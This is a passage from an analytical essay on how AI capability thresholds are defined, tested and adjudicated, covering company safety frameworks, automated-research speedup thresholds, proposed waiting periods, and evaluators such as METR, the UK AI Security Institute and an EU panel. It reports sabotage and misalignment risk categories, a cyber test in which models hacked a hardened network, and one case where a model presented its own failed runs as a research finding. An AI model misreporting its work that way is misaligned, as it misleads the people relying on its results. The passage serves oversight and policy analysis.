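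They also agreed that, in the meantime, AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions by themselves, companies should be more transparent, and governments should build the expertise to follow what companies are doing. They agreed that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside one company would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Governments could act on these recommendations without waiting for the authors to agree on when strong AGI will arrive.

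They left open the question that matters most for thresholds, which is how anyone would recognize strong AGI, or tell that it was getting close, early enough to respond. They also still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive and how much faster AI research would go once AI systems did most of it.

Some of the shared predictions can't help decide between the two camps. All five expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon. Scores have continued to climb, but both camps expected this, so neither has a reason to change its view. The same applies to their agreement that AI might still fail at some mundane tasks.

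The essay is thus only partly an adversarial collaboration in Kahneman's sense. It completes the first step, finding the exact point of disagreement, and begins the second, but it presents no new evidence gathered jointly. It was, however, published under its authors' own names and within about seven months of the original texts, faster than the Forecasting Research Institute produced its report.

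### Tests that opponents design together

The CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers started in 2026, comes closer to the third step. Its members have differing views about how fast AI will advance. They give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and closely study what happens. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded and needed human help only once, for a problem the researchers considered avoidable.

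This kind of test bears directly on the dispute between METR and critics such as Naam over whether results on tidy, checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work. An app store has its own reviewers and rules, and nobody designed it to be convenient for an AI agent. A skeptic can't dismiss the result as memorization of a public benchmark. The researchers can also tell whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because a website blocked automated visitors, which they couldn't learn from the score alone.

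A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. If an agent publishes an app at the first attempt, its true success rate could be 95% or 40%, so the result wouldn't establish whether it meets a threshold of 80%. Running the task 20 times would give a better estimate, but each run takes time and money, and Apple might object to a stream of nearly identical apps.

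A proponent could also call the success a turning point while a skeptic calls a simple app trivial, and both could sincerely believe they had expected it all along. To prevent this, each participant would have to write down, before the agent starts, a probability of success and how success or failure would change their larger view. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants did this but had no experiment to run. Opponents could do both by recording their forecasts before jointly testing a new model.

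## Capability thresholds written in advance

A developer that publishes a capability threshold commits to the threshold and its response before anyone knows which model will reach it, much as opponents record their forecasts before a joint test. Once a finished model is waiting for release, everyone can see whose launch a strict reading would delay. Two years earlier, people have less to gain from weakening the threshold. When the model arrives, they should only have to determine whether it can do what the threshold describes.

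Companies have mostly defined their capability thresholds in words and put off deciding how to test for them. Some have since also loosened their plans for what to do when a model reaches a threshold.

### From Seoul to 12 frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised that before the Paris summit of February 2025 they would publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

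Each company set its own thresholds without having to agree on shared ones, which made the commitments easier to sign but the resulting frameworks harder to compare.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks. Including Anthropic, that makes 12, the same as the number of companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 according to the International AI Safety Report. GovAI adds that laws in California, New York and the EU built on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them change it if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

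### The seven parts of a threshold

Suppose the harm a company fears is a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. The ability that would enable it might be breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Testers can't try this on real hospitals, so they choose a measurable stand-in, such as breaking into a simulated network. They then specify which network to use, which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and what counts as success. Models improve between tests, so a careful company adds a safety margin by setting the threshold somewhat below the danger point. Finally, the company names who will decide whether the threshold has been reached and states how it will respond.

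Experts can disagree about any of these parts. For example, an expert may accept that a model broke into the simulated network but doubt that it could break into a real one while a security team was watching.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one covers automated research.

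| Part | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Catastrophic risks in general, such as threats to human existence |
| Ability | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: unaided, develops working exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plans and runs novel attacks on hardened targets | Gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause that harm | None stated for cyber |
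| Stand-in | Hacking puzzles, known software flaws and simulated networks | Challenges in skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection | None stated for cyber |
| Test | Automated tests first, then closer study by experts | "Early warning" evaluations | Left to each risk report |
| Safety margin | Preset scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold | An alert level below the threshold | None stated for cyber |
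| Decision maker | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Response | Safeguards before release for High, and during development for Critical | Stronger security, and a documented case for safety before release | None tied to a cyber threshold |

Anthropic does consider cyberattacks, despite what the last column may suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. But outsiders can't check such a pause against a threshold set in advance, nor could they have used one to object if Anthropic had decided not to pause.

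### The same model under different wording

The differences between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording are large enough to change a verdict. The models in this table are invented.

| What the model can do | OpenAI's High threshold | Google DeepMind's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in important software by itself, but can't run a whole attack | Crossed, because automating discovery and exploitation is enough | Unclear, because defenders might use the same ability to fix the flaws first |
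| Makes skilled criminals ten times as productive, but needs them at every step | Arguable, because both of OpenAI's examples involve automation | Probably crossed, if the extra attacks do severe harm |
| Runs whole attacks unaided, but only against small firms with weak defences | Probably not crossed, because the targets are not "reasonably hardened" | Crossed if many small attacks add up to severe harm |

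OpenAI's wording is mainly about what the model can do, which testers can study in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's is about what would happen if attackers had the model, so deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold requires a forecast about criminals and defenders as well as a test result. This wording is closer to what people fear, but experts would find it harder to agree on whether a model meets it.

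Thresholds also differ in how much harm they require. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet the bill's threshold but fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

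### When a company cannot rule out the danger

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards to models without having established that the models were dangerous. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Otherwise the model needed the stronger set, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. That month Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the biological threshold, but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent in July, acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

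The "cannot rule out" rule reverses the burden of proof. If safeguards are required only when tests prove a model dangerous, a developer with poor tests can release its model freely, because those tests may fail to show the danger. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, poor tests lead to safeguards, so a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to test well.

The rule also lets experts agree on an action without agreeing on the facts. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the net loss from going without safeguards that turn out to be needed. Safeguards are worth adding if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

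p > F / (F + M)

Experts can agree on safeguards without agreeing on the probability of harm only if false alarms do little damage compared with the harm itself. If M is 99 times F, safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. The nine experts in the earlier example, who put the chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon at between 5% and 60%, would then all favour safeguards. But if M is only four times F, the cut-off is 20%, and the four experts who said 5% would object.

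The drawbacks of biological safeguards are fairly small. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that a version of its classifiers for blocking dangerous requests raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. On ten million requests a day, that would be 38,000 extra refusals, some of them to biologists with good reasons to ask. Anthropic's policy reduces the number of such refusals by exempting trusted users from some of the filters.

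Frequent alarms have a less visible drawback. If every new model triggers the stronger safeguards, the trigger no longer distinguishes worrying models from the rest, and the dispute moves to the next threshold up, where the response may be a long delay or a halt. F is much larger there, so experts who were happy to accept a filter as a precaution will want to know whether the danger is real.

The rule also does not specify who decides that a danger has been ruled out. If the developer decides, it can avoid the safeguards by accepting weak evidence from its own tests.

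### Words that do not settle the question

A model crosses Anthropic's biological threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. If students with the model complete 30% more steps in a trial than students without it, two experts could disagree about whether that help is significant. A numerical threshold would settle this, but companies are reluctant to set one while nobody knows how many extra completed steps make a weapon likely.

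The threshold for AI research shows how much work it takes to put a number on a threshold. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. "Dramatic" means at least double the earlier rate, with the automation of research plausibly among the causes.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so the total is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

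Anthropic's February 2026 wording could have meant that the productivity of researchers must double. The April version made clear that progress itself has to double. If AI made every researcher twice as productive but a shortage of chips held them back, progress might rise by only a third.

In July Anthropic decided that a doubling would not count if AI only offset a slowdown from another cause. Suppose slower chip production would cut the ninefold gain to threefold, half the usual rate, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it reasoned that a steady rate could be a sign that the trend will continue.

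The distinction is sensible, but it was the second change to the definition in about three months, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Careful wording also can't make up for imprecise measurement. The range around METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic runs from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate, which is well below and well above the threshold of two.

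### Tests that run out too early

Many safety tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide someone through making one. But the test stops being useful once models pass it, because laboratory work also takes practical skill, and a model that answers every question may still be unable to give that guidance.

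Once models pass the tests for a threshold, the company can neither rule the danger out nor demonstrate it. Anthropic reached this point with its AI research threshold. In February 2026 it wrote on its policy's update page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, taking the precaution without settling the question, as it had with the biological safeguards.

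The July 2026 policy is similarly cautious about thresholds in general. In it, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific" detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This leaves some of the argument until after the model exists, which advance thresholds were meant to avoid.

### Revision as the models approach

Companies need to revise their thresholds to correct the mistakes of 2023, but a company that can do so at any time can also move a threshold just before a model reaches it. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes with a reason for nearly every one, so outsiders can at least examine them.

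| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching the threshold for AI systems that copy themselves and adapt now leads to more tests instead of automatic safeguards | The abilities first chosen would not justify the stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | An argument that a model is far from the threshold replaces tests chosen in advance | Preset tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early |
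| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry | If careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
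| April and July 2026 | Anthropic redefines "double the rate of progress" | Readers found the wording unclear, and discussion raised new cases |

Some of these changes followed failures to meet the old rules. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and the argument is plausible, but doubling a deadline after missing it invites suspicion.

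Anthropic also replaced its numerical safety margin with informal estimates. The original policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish such a margin, and that nobody knew how to predict one with confidence. Using informal estimates was more honest than keeping a number without a basis, though it left outsiders with less to check.

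The timing of the May 2025 change drew the sharpest criticism. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before announcing that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model to need it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because a would-be bioterrorist is more likely to trick a public model than to recruit an employee, but it would have been much more convincing a year earlier.

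Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite changed what the company commits to do when a model crosses a threshold more than it changed the thresholds themselves. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. Most realistic situations fall between these two cases, with several companies close together and some of them less careful.

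GovAI on balance defends the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a fair point about one company, but the change removes much of the early policy's value for agreement on thresholds, because an expert finding that a model has crossed a threshold no longer leads to a known result.

Anthropic's November declaration is one piece of evidence against the suspicion that the company revises its policy only to avoid its requirements. The company declared that it had met the threshold for AI research, even though its July change had made that threshold harder to meet. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the declaration on what it expected from future models.

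OpenAI has changed its framework less often but in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, rated models at four levels in each of four areas, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and required OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also dropped persuasion as a tracked area, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and investigations.

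The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, say so publicly and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the risk. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models, a change its summary had left out. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, can bring out abilities that a standard test misses.

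Companies could answer much of this criticism by judging their existing models under both the old and the new wording whenever they revise a threshold. If the results match, the change is probably a clarification. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, outsiders would know to ask about that difference.

### A wait before models help build their successors

In November 2026, the question of how to word thresholds reached Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for a federal law. One would let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Another would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI.

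The limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend it substantially. Amodei argues that self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data, which doesn't need to be banned. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds the next, with no person involved or able to follow the process. A waiting period would slow this cycle without requiring lawmakers to specify which kinds of help are too much.

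Newsletters and news summaries describe the rule as applying to "significantly more capable" models, but *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's phrase as a model "with significantly greater capabilities". The first wording does appear in Anthropic's scaling policy, which requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that Anthropic itself determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no numerical threshold for making that decision.

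The policy at least specifies what the new model has to surpass, which the quoted proposal does not. The choice of baseline matters because a company could improve a model in small steps. Six improvements of 12% each nearly double a model's time horizon, though no version looks significantly better than the one before. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole.

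Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, safety and security research can use the new model from the first day. Someone will therefore have to classify the research as well as the model. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

Estimates of how much time a wait would gain come mainly from one model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran it separately. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

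| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

The two later milestones are delayed by more than a single wait because several generations of models would each have to wait. The delay is still shorter than those waits combined because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it covers every small improvement, so they would be smaller if "significantly" were read loosely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould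 and Bostock note that Amodei himself had written of gaining a year or two.

Even a short wait could help experts reach agreement, because it gives them time to examine a model before the company uses it to develop the next one. METR's one to two weeks of testing would just fit into a 14-day wait. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment, which would fit into a 60-day wait.

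But someone must first decide whether the wait applies. The developer could decide immediately, since it has the model and the test results, but it also has the most to lose from a delay. In September, Karpf (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning.

An outside evaluator would be more independent, but today's measurements may be too coarse. The 95% interval around METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned more than three and a half doublings, so METR could not have said whether a successor was twice as capable.

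Parekh mentions another candidate, a "perplexity" yardstick from OpenAI that Amodei credits in his essay. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is precise and quick to compute, and it doesn't saturate as an exam does. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do once developers train them to use tools, so a regulator that relied on perplexity alone could miss the improvements that matter most for automated research.

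That leaves the government. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by agencies or organizations they license, and a "qualified agency" with power over how long the wait lasts. Lifland supports letting the government block models but thinks the state of the science makes contested judgment calls unavoidable. He sees more promise in limits on how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could check without judging a model's capability.

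If Congress prefers the waiting period, it could borrow the "cannot rule out" rule and apply the period to every new frontier model unless the developer shows that the model is not significantly better than the last one that completed it. The agency would then have to interpret "significantly better" only when a company asked for an exemption.

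## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Someone has to examine the evidence and announce whether a model has crossed a threshold, however carefully a company or legislature has worded it. In 2026, developers and a government testing institute did this for frontier models, and the US government forced two models off the market. The European Union also has an expert panel with the legal power to issue alerts.

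| Decider | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | Speed in 2026 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Its own staff and the reviewers it admits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Three months from "not yet" in August to "met" in November | Whatever the company's own policy requires |
| Government tester (UK AI Security Institute) | The institute's staff | The institute, on its own findings | About four months from OpenAI's first warning to the institute's result | Advice, with no power to block a release |
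| Panel with legal standing (EU) | Up to 60 independent experts | The panel issues an alert, and the European Commission decides what to do | No publicly known case | A possible investigation |
| Executive (US Commerce Department) | Officials | Officials | 19 days from withdrawal to restoration | Immediate withdrawal of the models |

### How a developer reaches a verdict

At Anthropic, staff set out the evidence in a risk report, and nobody votes on the conclusion. The company's great advantage is that its staff use new models before outsiders know the models exist, and that they can look at training data, failed experiments and complaints from colleagues.

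Anthropic has tried two kinds of check on its drafts. In one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a warning that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's own work. A check like this could catch a sentence that contradicts an internal document, but it is much less useful for judging whether Claude models are dangerous.

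The other check is outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But under those terms, a reader who sees a favourable review can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms.

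A developer also controls how much of its uncertainty the public sees. In August, Anthropic announced that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, the threshold it had set for automated research. The news site SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public report with METR's account of the private one. In the public report, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a factor above two plausible.

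METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from two. The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but an official who read it would probably have thought the threshold was not close to being crossed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. The two organizations differed over whether those models had crossed the threshold, and METR found it plausible that they already had.

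### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also asked its employees whether a model could do a researcher's job. It reports the answers in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

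Asking researchers this is sensible because they use the models on real work every day and notice failures that no benchmark covers. A junior researcher's job is also a good bar for ruling a danger out, since a model that can't do that job can't replace the whole research staff.

The February risk report used such a survey, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the number of people asked, the framing, and the coarseness of the answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

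Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and all said no, as many as 17% of their colleagues could hold the opposite view, at the 95% confidence level. Coarse answers also lose information. An employee who sees a 5% chance that the model could do the job and one who sees a 45% chance would both answer "no", though the second estimate should worry the company far more.

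The framing of the question matters most. If a model did 80% of a junior researcher's work, the answer would still be "no", even though the model could speed up research a great deal. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

In some surveys, people instead estimate how much AI speeds up their work, but these estimates can be unreliable. A LessWrong thread by wunan discusses a system card in which heavy users of Claude estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was that Claude doubled their productivity, and the mean was more than triple, so a few people must have given very high figures. One participant in the thread didn't believe the numbers, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR trial had shown this tendency. Its 16 experienced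 programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging how much time they save.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it relied on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on unpublished material, such as internal test suites and monitoring. The review's conclusion was sound, but it came out in May, three months after the model.

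OpenAI asked its researchers a more promising question, which was what they would give up to keep their AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. A team of ten would thus be about as happy with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents, so each person with agents is worth roughly 1.7 people without them.

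Staff at Anthropic gave a far higher figure in informal emoji polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The companies and their models differ, and nobody had anything to lose by answering either question. Still, asking people to weigh agents against colleagues probably gets a more careful answer than asking how fast they feel.

### A government test of hacking ability

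The clearest official finding of the year came on 1 December, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute tested whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. It had hardened the network with the National Cyber Security Centre and left no deliberate way in.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

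If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts, its true success rate on that network is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But several conditions of the test affect how far the result applies elsewhere.

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The test measured what the models can do, not what a user of the public version can get from them |
| No security team was defending the network | Success was easier than it would be against a company that watches for intruders |
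| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | Success was easier, by an unknown amount |
| The network had no planted weakness | Success was harder than on a network designed to have a solution |
| All the runs used one network | The success rate on other networks could be quite different |

Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for testing a capability threshold, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model. That choice does limit what the public should conclude from the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result does not mean anyone with the public version can break into a real company. The setup error is more awkward, but the institute could correct it and rerun the test, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost only $168.

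The institute said its result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the higher of the company's two levels. OpenAI had announced in August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased.

Zero Energy is good evidence that the models meet the part of OpenAI's definition about novel attacks on hardened targets. The network was hardened, the models had no help, and according to the institute both did original security research. The result is weak evidence that they meet the other part, about exploits for many real-world critical systems, because it comes from a single simulated network.

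An earlier test suggested the opposite. The security company Irregular examined GPT-6 Astra in September and found that it could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the testers may have allowed the model different tools, time and starting access. An expert choosing between the findings would need those details more than another score.

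Irregular's figures also suggest that the absence of defenders matters most among the institute's conditions. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking simulated networks and finding weaknesses, but it scored only 52% for evading detection, against 51% for the older model. Evasion hardly matters without defenders, so governments would learn more from adding a team of them to Zero Energy than from another dozen runs without one.

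The test is already uninformative about newer models. Experts spent five months building the network and expected it to last, but the models completed it the first time the institute tried them. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did, so the institute could not tell from the success rate that a model was getting close. The institute now needs a harder network, and if that takes another five months to build, it may again arrive after the models it was meant to test.

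The institute belongs to a government department but cannot stop a release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is useful to network operators, but it leaves OpenAI to decide how to handle its own models.

### The EU's qualified alert

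Unlike the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, the EU AI Act gives independent scientists a formal way to start an investigation. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, adopted in March 2025, provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

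To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", a class with extra legal duties. The alert must give a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons.

The alert requires only suspicion, which is a much lower bar than proof. This makes it similar to the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to biological weapons, except that the people who raise the alert don't sell the model. Experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous might still agree that someone should check.

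Article 90 contains no voting rule, because the Act leaves the procedure for alerts to the implementing regulation. The size of the majority matters less for an alert than for a scientific verdict, because an alert only prompts the regulator to investigate whether something is wrong. A mistaken alert leads to an unnecessary inquiry rather than the withdrawal of a product.

After an alert arrives, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to take any measures, but the AI Office must tell the Board about any it takes.

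The Commission has strong powers. It can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require access to its source code. It can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The panel itself has much weaker access. Its members must ask the Commission to request anything they need from a company, and the Commission can refuse. An alert about an unreleased model would therefore depend on a leak, a whistleblower or the company's own disclosures.

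No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may still have issued one, because Article 90 doesn't require it to publish its alerts. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a natural subject for an alert, since the panel needs only grounds for suspicion. Until the panel uses this power openly, nobody can say whether 60 experts can agree on an alert in a week or in six months.

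### An order with unpublished criteria

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. The order led to a withdrawal in one day, whereas an EU alert could do so only after an investigation.

An executive order that month had called for a less strict "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

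Someone who already thought the models were too dangerous to sell could support the withdrawal, and someone worried about precedent could oppose it. But unless they knew the government's threshold, neither could tell whether the models had crossed it or the government had made a mistake.

The models' return is just as hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether the models passed a test, Anthropic changed them or officials reconsidered. Companies preparing their next models need to know which happened so they can decide whether to improve their safeguards, their test scores or their relations with the department.

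Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to pass published test questions, and a detailed list of worrying cyber abilities might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish what the tests cover and what result crosses a threshold, as examiners publish a syllabus and a pass mark. It could also show the full tests to a congressional committee or an outside auditor. Publishing the thresholds would let experts debate whether they are right, which they can't do while the thresholds are secret.

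### November's three findings on automated research

Within two weeks in November 2026, three organizations published findings on how far AI had taken over AI research, and the findings seem to contradict each other. OpenAI reported that its agents were finishing nearly half of a common kind of research task, Epoch AI found no model that met its standard for an employee, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

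OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

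Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every result would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

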